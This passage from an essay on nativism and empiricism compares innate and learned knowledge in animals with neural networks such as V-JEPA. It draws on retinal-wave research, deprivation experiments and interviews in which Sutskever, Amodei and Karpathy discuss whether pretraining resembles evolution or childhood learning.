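They describe evolution as another blind fitting process, in which genes accumulate adjustments over generations as synapses do over a lifetime, and natural selection acts as the training objective. They suggest that seeing evolution and learning as closely related processes on different timescales should make the debate about nature and nurture much less heated.

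The similarity is real, but the source of the fit still matters. In the paper's own demonstration, what the network could handle depended on which examples it was trained on. An animal fitted to its ancestors' world should therefore behave differently from one fitted only to its own experience whenever those two worlds differ. The chicks that resisted evidence against object permanence may be an example.

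Hasson and colleagues accept that no brain is a blank slate, since evolution tunes the body, the layout of circuits and sometimes the connections themselves, as in the retina, whose wiring hardly changes with experience. But they see little need for innate knowledge of objects, number or grammar, and think it would be inefficient to hardwire anything a brain can learn from the world. Pandey and colleagues therefore list direct fit among the empiricist views. Direct fit still relies on the distinction between innate and learned, because it attributes the circuits to evolution and the knowledge of objects to experience.

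The claim about inefficiency depends on how large a penalty learning carries. In the simulations of evolution, each generation still had to learn much of the solution when the penalty was small, while selection favoured innate ability when mistakes were dangerous.

### Why a trait has no genetic share

Ethologists tested whether a behavior was innate by depriving an animal of the chance to learn it. For example, they raised a songbird without letting it hear its own species and waited to see what it sang the following spring. If it sang the normal song, they called the song innate.

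The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that such an experiment shows only that the bird can do without the particular experience the researchers withheld. One of his examples came from the Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had watched chick embryos develop inside the egg. Newly hatched chicks peck without practice, but Kuo saw that the embryo's head rests on its chest, where the heartbeat rocks it up and down days before the chick nods by itself. If that early movement contributes to pecking, the relevant experience begins before hatching. Tinbergen accepted the criticism, and by 1963 he was writing that researchers could correctly state only which part of the environment had turned out not to matter.

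Another objection is that a trait can't be divided into genetic and environmental parts that add up to the whole. V-JEPA shows why. Training on the tutorial videos raised its object-permanence score by 34 points, and all of that gain depends on the videos. Almost all of it also depends on the training objective, since a video network that predicted raw pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks. If we credit each ingredient with the gain lost without it, the two shares add up to nearly 200%.

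Researchers can estimate what percentage of the differences within a group comes from each cause, but those percentages don't describe any single member of the group. If engineers trained a hundred networks with the same objective on different videos, the videos would explain all the systematic differences in their scores. If they used the same videos and a hundred different objectives, the objectives would explain them. The philosopher James Tabery traces part of the long quarrel over nature and nurture to the fact that some scientists study the sources of variation in a population while others study how a trait develops in an individual.

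We can't identify what is innate by looking at genes either. The Brains Blog's *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution* points out that genetic causation is neither necessary nor sufficient for innateness. It isn't sufficient because genes help cause everything an animal learns.

These are good reasons to give up the idea that genes build some traits alone, but weaker reasons to give up the distinction between learned and unlearned. An eye needs oxygen, nutrients and the right temperature to develop, but the embryo doesn't learn from them how to build an eye. This is why Samuels defines innateness by the absence of learning, not by the absence of environmental influence. *Conceived This Way* responds to the objection more directly, using recent work on causation to measure how much each factor contributes to a trait. But the result depends on the range over which each factor could vary, and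 nobody can say what the normal range of training objectives is for V-JEPA.

### Tracing the information

Lorenz answered his critics in 1965 with a narrower claim. He stopped calling whole traits innate and asked where the information that makes a trait fit the animal's surroundings comes from. People get calluses where their skin rubs, so the position of a callus reflects what has happened to that person. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will later press on the ground. Nothing has rubbed there yet, so the information must have come from their ancestors, through natural selection.

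Unlike shares of a trait, amounts of information do add up. Let *E* be the feature of the environment that matters, *G* what the animal inherits and *X* what it experiences. Then

I(*E*; *G* and *X*) = I(*E*; *G*) + I(*E*; *X* given *G*)

where I is the number of bits that one thing provides about another. Take the water fleas that grow a helmet when they detect predators. Suppose that half of all lineages live in ponds where predators are present nine years out of ten, and the other half in ponds where they are present one year in ten. Over all the ponds, whether a flea will need a helmet is an even bet, or one bit. If its genes reflect which kind of pond its ancestors lived in, it inherits 0.53 bits, and the smell of a predator supplies the other 0.47.

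The result depends on counting inheritance first. If we counted a perfectly reliable smell first, it would get credit for the whole bit, because genes could add nothing. But a flea has its genes before it smells anything, so it is reasonable to count them first.

Engineered systems can also be divided into built-in and learned parts. In 2017 Google DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, starting *tabula rasa* and without studying human games. Marcus objected that its programmers had built in the rules, a procedure for searching through moves and countermoves, network layers that recognise a pattern anywhere on the board, and a way of exploiting the board's symmetries. They left out the use of symmetries in the version that played chess, where rotating the board changes the game. The program learned to judge positions by playing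 against itself, and the rest came from people who knew Go. Marcus considered DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games closer to a blank slate because it had no built-in rules or search.

### Learning before there is anything to see

Some information that reaches a developing brain, such as the pattern of retinal waves, comes from neither the outside world nor a direct genetic instruction. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of these waves in mice, whose eyes open two weeks after birth. During the middle stage, which covers roughly the first ten days of life, a wave crosses part of the retina about once a minute, so the brain receives about 14,000 of them.

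Ge and colleagues reported in 2021 that some of these waves imitate what a mouse will see when it runs forward. The American Association for the Advancement of Science's announcement of the result, *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see*, compared the waves to dreaming of walking through a world not yet experienced.

The pattern of retinal waves might guide the brain's wiring, or the waves' activity might just keep cells healthy while chemical signals guide the wiring. Only guidance by the pattern resembles learning. *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* (Feller, 2009) argues for such guidance in one case, where fibres from the two eyes sort themselves into separate territories deeper in the brain. Disrupting the normal firing pattern prevents this sorting.

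Experiments with mutant mice suggest that some early structure depends on waves and some does not. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that the retinas of mice lacking most of the first week's waves lose almost all selectivity for horizontal motion, whereas mice raised without visual experience develop normal maps of preferred direction. The researchers could not work out how the waves produce this effect. By contrast, *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* reports that the retina's map of preferred orientations, such as vertical or horizontal bars, forms without normal waves and without vision.

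#### Networks trained on waves

Computer models show what a learner could get from spontaneous neural activity. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, generated wave-like images using a rule with three settings that govern how activity spreads between neighbouring cells. They then applied an algorithm that breaks images into statistically independent parts. It produced detectors for edges at particular positions and angles, similar to those it produces from photographs of rocks and trees and to cells in the first visual area of the cortex. It produced no such detectors from pure random noise.

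Albert and colleagues called this "innate learning", because a brain could use the same strategy on its own activity before the eyes open and on real scenes afterwards. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* (Behpour, Field and Albert, 2021) extends the idea to activity that starts deeper in the visual system.

Justin Wood's laboratory went further in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*. The researchers generated 160,000 images of waves and trained transformers to give similar summaries to images less than a third of a second apart and different summaries to images further apart. The transformers developed three features of newborn visual systems. Their early layers became sensitive to edges, and their later layers became more sensitive to shape than to colour and drew on larger areas of the image. None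 of these features developed when the researchers shuffled the order of the images, so the networks were learning from how the waves moved.

The laboratory's choice of transformers strengthens the result. Convolutional networks are a poor test of whether a learner can develop edge detectors, because their design favours local patterns and they already contain edge detectors before training. *ReWaRD* (2023) had used convolutional networks and trained them with labels, which a fetus does not have. It reports that pretraining on waves helped about as much as a leading conventional method.

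#### Who supplied the waves?

Wood's laboratory goes too far in concluding that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. It took the settings of its wave simulator, such as how often waves start and how long cells rest between them, from recordings of chick retinas, and an animal needs genes to build a retina that behaves this way.

The random part of each wave carries no information about the world. Anything useful that the trained networks contain, such as a readiness for edges, must therefore come from the simulator's settings, the learning rule or the design of the network. Training on waves can put this information into a usable form, spread over the 23 million or more weights of these transformers, but it can't add to it. A short recipe for waves is a plausible way to get a lot of structure through the genomic bottleneck. (The separation is not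 perfect in mice, because light passing through the closed eyelids can influence the last stage of waves.)

*Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) makes the recipe explicit. Before a network meets its environment, it receives imaginary observations, *o*, which a simple random process generates:

*o*(*t*+1) = *o*(*t*) + α(μ − *o*(*t*)) + *W*(*t*)

Each observation drifts back towards an average μ at a speed set by α, while *W* adds random nudges. Optimisation tunes μ, α and the pattern of the nudges, and so shapes the experiences from which the network first learns. The network then changes its connections by the same rules when it receives real observations.

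Even meaningless data can give a network a useful start. *Target noise* (2026) trains networks to output random noise before they begin their real task, which changes the patterns they learn most easily afterwards. The noise contains no information about the task, so the networks go through this training without learning any facts. The benefit is more like that of the scrambled weights in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment.

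The stricter definitions classify these cases differently:

| Trait | Not learned (Marcus) | Working at the first relevant encounter (Spelke) | Information inherited (Lorenz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rat's fear of the smell of foxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge detection learned from retinal waves | No | Yes | Yes |
| Object permanence, if every infant learns it by watching | No | No | No, only the means of learning it |
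| A language from a pill, taken before hearing the language | Yes | Yes | No |

Retinal waves pose no problem for Spelke's definition. But if "innate" means "not learned from the individual's own experience", we have to decide whether a fetus experiences them, which seems to be a question about words. It is clearer to say that the animal learned from signals whose form it inherited.

### One set of weights, many robots

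Suppose engineers train a video network until it expects hidden objects to continue to exist, then copy its weights into a new warehouse robot. On the robot's first day, someone rolls a ball behind a crate, and the robot turns its camera to the far side to wait for it. This expectation is learned relative to the training run. It is also innate relative to the robot's own life, by Spelke's definition, because it was working when the robot first encountered a hidden object. The two descriptions are compatible because they are relative to different starting points.

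The information came from the training videos, and so from the experience of the people who filmed them, and none of it came from the robot's camera. The dispute about V-JEPA is over whether those videos stand for an infant's experience or its ancestors', and the source of the information is the same either way.

The timing of the copy can change whether the robot's expectation counts as innate, but the expectation comes from the videos either way. If the robot works for a year and then receives the weights in a software update, the update is something like the language pill. The robot never learned the expectation, but *Conceived This Way* would count it as acquired because it wasn't there when the robot was built.

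Copying would also let robots routinely inherit what other robots have learned, which animals can't do. Suppose the robot's weights keep changing as it works, and it learns where the loading bay is. If engineers copy its weights into a second robot, that robot will know the way on its first day. Darwin believed that habits could sometimes become hereditary like this, and his follower George Romanes called such habits secondary instincts, to distinguish them from instincts produced by natural selection. In the late nineteenth century, August Weismann argued against the idea, because an animal sets aside its reproductive cells early in development, where its habits can't affect them.

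In animals, innate knowledge usually concerns something stable and important because it has passed through selection over many generations. This gives Cain's argument from natural selection some force. The common inference from "innate" to "stable and important" fails for machines, because a robot's innate knowledge could be the position of a loading bay that its owners will move next week.

Robots also make deprivation experiments much easier to interpret. After a robot has worked in a warehouse for a year, engineers can't tell by looking at a weight whether its value came from the original training or from the warehouse. But they can load the stored original weights into an identical robot and test it. If that robot passes, the year of work wasn't needed for the ability being tested. Lehrman could object to any experiment on a bird that the bird had other relevant experiences, perhaps in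 the egg. The engineers know that the robot with the stored weights has had no relevant experience beyond its original training.

### What is still in dispute

Nativists and empiricists can state their disagreement without the word "innate". In *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis describe it as a disagreement about the acquisition base, the unlearned mental structures that make all of a person's later learning possible. Robert Long, in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, treats the same disagreement as also arising in the building of artificial systems, where the base is whatever the engineers supply.

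Much of the argument is about how specialised the innate base is. As Marcus points out, Noam Chomsky's language acquisition device, the best-known nativist proposal, is an innate mechanism for learning. The proposal is nativist because the mechanism is specifically for language. The philosopher Fiona Cowie also describes a dispute over whether minds learn through special-purpose faculties or general ones. Edge detection acquired from retinal waves fits both accounts, since edges are useful for seeing almost anything. A mechanism that produced expectations about hidden objects, but not about other equally difficult regularities, would favour the nativists.

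Researchers also disagree about how much experience an individual needs to develop an ability, which can be hard to judge from age alone. Young children treat "uncle" as a word for men of a certain appearance, but at about four they come to understand the whole set of family terms in their language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on innate and acquired characteristics describes this change as happening all at once and at around the same age, although the systems of terms vary a great deal between languages. Some psychologists infer that internal growth drives it. Children still need relatives and words for them, and they plainly learn who counts as an uncle, but their readiness to think of families as systems may not be learned. An ability that appears late can therefore owe little to the details of experience, just as one that appears at birth may depend on retinal waves.

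Deprivation experiments give the most direct evidence of which experiences an animal can do without, as long as researchers say exactly what they withheld. The chicks, for example, had not seen an object being hidden. Hasson and colleagues support their position with a 2017 study by Arcaro and colleagues, who raised monkeys without letting them see faces. The monkeys did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, but they did develop patches for other categories and an orderly map of the visual field. Marcus cites a study from the same year in which human fetuses in the last months of pregnancy distinguished face-like patterns from upside-down ones before they had ever seen a face. Both results can be true, because primates may start with a simple preference for face-like arrangements and build the specialised cortex only after seeing real faces.

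## Could pretraining be like neither?

Pretraining draws on the work of the adults who wrote the texts and filmed the videos, which neither a genome nor an infant's own eyes can supply. This is one reason some people who build large models doubt that pretraining matches either evolution or childhood. Three of them explained their views to Patel between October 2025 and February 2026, giving different reasons.

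### No human analogue

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue. Patel then raised two possible comparisons, one with the first 13 to 18 years of life, when people earn little but learn how the world works, and one with three billion years of evolution. Sutskever granted that pretraining resembles both and "tries to play the role of both", but he thought the differences were large.

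A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model is trained on and knows much less, but Sutskever argued that the teenager knows it more deeply and doesn't make some of the mistakes that models make. He also questioned the comparison with evolution, recalling a man he had read about who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks evolution may have built in something like a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how well things are going before the final result arrives. He said a model might get one from pretraining, but that this isn't obvious. One patient recalled from memory is thin evidence, but newborns do feel hunger and distress when things go badly, while a network in pretraining has only its prediction error.

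Sutskever also argued that humans probably have a better general way of learning, and not just a complicated set of inherited expectations. He finds it plausible that evolution explains why people learn so efficiently in vision, hearing and movement. He recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. But people also reliably learn algebra and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

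This is a good argument against explaining all human efficiency by inherited knowledge of particular subjects. It is a weaker argument against evolution's importance, because people would have inherited the better way of learning too. The argument also leaves out teaching. Pupils learn algebra from teachers, in a notation people have improved over centuries, so some of the efficiency may come from culture.

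Sutskever's argument gives no reason to doubt that infants are born with object permanence, the expectation that hidden objects persist. Animals have had to deal with hidden objects for hundreds of millions of years.

### A place in between

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a compromise in February 2026, when he spoke to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He accepts that there is a puzzle, because models need far more data than people do, and he notes that they start with much less structure than a brain. Yet a trained model adapts well to what it finds in a context of a million tokens. Amodei therefore places pretraining between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. From slowest to fastest, the order is:

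1. Evolution
2. Pretraining, and the reinforcement learning that follows it
3. Long-term human learning
4. In-context learning
5. Short-term human learning
6. Immediate human reactions

He seems to have put in-context learning at about the right timescale. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Patel's doubt was about learning that takes months. His video editors gradually learn what he and his audience like, and he has found no way to teach a model like that. Amodei replied that people rarely make this complaint about programming. Patel thought programming was a special case, because the code itself is a record of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei agreed, and said that a model can read the code into its context and skip the months a new engineer would need. So the two mainly disagree about how much of what a newcomer has to learn in other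 jobs exists in a form that a model can read.

Patel also saw a tension in Amodei's position. Amodei had suggested that pretraining may be wasteful because it stands in for evolution, and that the trained model then learns quickly from its context. Patel asked why, in that case, companies build training environments, or simulated tasks, for single skills such as using the office messaging program Slack. Amodei answered that the aim is to cover a broad range of tasks. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, trained on a narrow collection of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembered it, and did badly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, though not very well. As training environments become more varied, he expects reinforcement learning to generalise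 in the same way.

This explains why a company would want many environments, but not why a model that already learns well from its context needs them. The environments may act as an outer loop that improves the model's in-context learning. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on ten, a hundred and a thousand simulated programs, then giving each copy a new program. If this explanation is right, copies trained on more programs should need fewer examples to learn the new one, whereas if each environment teaches only its own skill, all the copies should need about the same number.

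That prediction comes from the theory of meta-learning, and it would be the same wherever Amodei placed pretraining on his list. The list is closer to a description. It ranks the processes roughly by how long they take, and a different measure would give a different order. If the measure were how long the results survive, in-context learning would come last, because its results disappear with the context, whereas people remember some of what they learn in a minute for years. To predict anything, the list would also need distances, such as how many more examples a model needs than an adult to learn the same rule, and Amodei didn't offer any. He said he didn't know the full answer and guessed that the puzzle probably doesn't matter. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether training works, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use a network as evidence about infants.

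### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution" because it does the same job as evolution, though with a different result. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, describes that job as solving a cold start problem. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. Evolution gave the zebra a good starting point, and engineers get theirs by training a network to imitate what people have written on the internet. Karpathy calls the resulting models ghosts because they are imitations of people based on the documents people have left behind, and he compares ghosts and animals to planes and birds.

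He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who would rather build machines that learn as animals do, from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton says that supervised learning, in which a learner is given the correct response and adjusts towards it, doesn't occur in animals. Karpathy agrees. An animal can watch another animal do something, but nobody moves its muscles for it. The closest exception he could think of was an adult guiding a child's hand to show how to use a spoon. A language model, by contrast, is given the right next word at every position in its training data.

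The objection has less force against V-JEPA. A language model learns to do what writers did, because the words in a document are the writer's actions, but V-JEPA learns from video, which mostly shows events. An infant who expects a ball to come out from behind a sofa also finds out the right answer by watching, without anyone supplying the correct movements.

Karpathy's position leads to predictions that neither of the other readings makes. His later post, *The space of minds*, compares what evolution rewards with what a language model's training rewards. An animal that fails at any one of many vital tasks may die, so evolution favours all-round competence. A language model that can't count the letters in a word doesn't die, so its abilities can be very uneven. Its first and strongest habit is to imitate human text, so its mistakes should lean towards what people usually write.

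Karpathy gave an example of such a mistake in his interview with Patel. In nanochat, a small program he had just written for building a chatbot, he had replaced a standard component that coordinates several chips with his own version. The coding models he tried kept telling him to use the standard one. Zvi reports the same habit in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thinks it is sensible to assume that almost nobody writes that component themselves, and that the models' real failing was sticking to that assumption after being told otherwise. Coding models improved quickly after the interview, and by February 2026 Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. But Karpathy's prediction is about which way the remaining mistakes lean, not how many there are. An infant or a zebra has no memory of what millions of adults usually do, so it shouldn't make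 comparable mistakes.

### Data made by adults

Karpathy's ghosts depend on what people have left behind, and this dependence is central to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). Gopnik, a psychologist known for her work on how children learn, and her colleagues argue that a large model is a cultural technology, like writing, print or a library, that lets people use information others have gathered. When a chatbot helps someone with a job application, the help really comes from thousands of earlier applicants. People and other animals, by contrast, act on a changing world, build their own models of it, and revise them as evidence comes in.

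On this view, a learner can get knowledge from culture as well as from its genes and its own discoveries. Shalizi (2025), one of Gopnik's co-authors, points out that culture always passes from one mind to another through something external, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. The tutorial clips that V-JEPA trained on are demonstrations. The network still had to learn from them, but people who already understood objects had decided what the clips would show.

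This matters most for text. The sentence "The ball rolled under the sofa, so she fetched a broom" makes sense only if the ball still exists under the sofa. The writer knew that, and a language model can learn it from many such sentences without any pictures of balls.

Physics determines most of what happens in a video, since a ball comes out from behind a sofa whoever is filming. But the person filming knows where the ball will come out, and may turn the camera towards the far end of the sofa as it disappears. A network that learns from the clip gets a hint about the hidden ball from the camera's movement, and also sees the ball reappear. Editing can instead mislead the network, because everything in the picture may vanish at once at a cut between shots, which never happens to an infant.

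How much knowledge of hidden objects could come from people depends on the kind of data:

| Training data | Who chooses the view | How knowledge of hidden objects could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The writer | Directly, because people write about things that are out of sight |
| Online tutorials | The people who film and edit | Through where the camera turns and which shots the editor keeps |
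| Video from a child's head camera | The child | Through where the child looks, if it already expects hidden objects to persist |
| A fixed camera in a street | Whoever installed it | Hardly at all |

This gives nativists a new reply to V-JEPA's existence proof. They can say that the video was filmed by people born with knowledge of objects, so some of what evolution gave those people may have reached the network through their camera work. The network would then be a poor model of an infant who learned about objects without help. It would also be a poor model of a newborn, because newborns don't inherit camera operators' habits.

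The reply depends on how much the filming contributes, and some evidence suggests that its contribution is limited. People also filmed the short clips of hand movements, yet networks trained only on those clips stayed almost at chance, so human framing isn't enough by itself. It isn't always necessary either, since the networks in the simulated chick chamber learned to recognise objects, and PLATO learned object permanence from computer-generated scenes, though with the objects already separated. Infants also get some help from adults, who hold toys up in front of them and play peekaboo.

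### Taking away the camera operator

Researchers could measure the effect of filming with wide, high-resolution recordings from fixed cameras in places such as kitchens and playgrounds. A program would cut a smaller moving window out of each recording, and so do the job of the camera operator. It would do this in three ways:

- The window drifts at random.
- The window follows a moving object and stops where the object disappears.
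- The window follows the object and, when it disappears, moves on to where it will come out.

The events would be the same in every version. If a network trained on the third version did better than one trained on the second, the advantage would have to come from the operator's ability to anticipate hidden objects. The random version would show how much keeping objects in view helps on its own.

The original IntPhys would be a suitable test. V-JEPA passed it after training on 128 hours of varied video, so a similar number of hours of recordings might be enough. If all three networks failed, we would learn little, because the objects in the recordings might be too small or might rarely go behind anything.

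If only the third network passed, V-JEPA's success would depend partly on a guide who already knew the answer, and it would be much weaker evidence that infants could learn object permanence by watching. The guide in the experiment is never wrong, whereas a parent holding a rattle directs a baby's eyes to the right place only some of the time. If all three networks passed, the nativist's reply would not undermine the comparison with infants on knowledge of objects. The reply would still apply to language models, because a person has to decide what to write and text therefore has no equivalent of a fixed camera.
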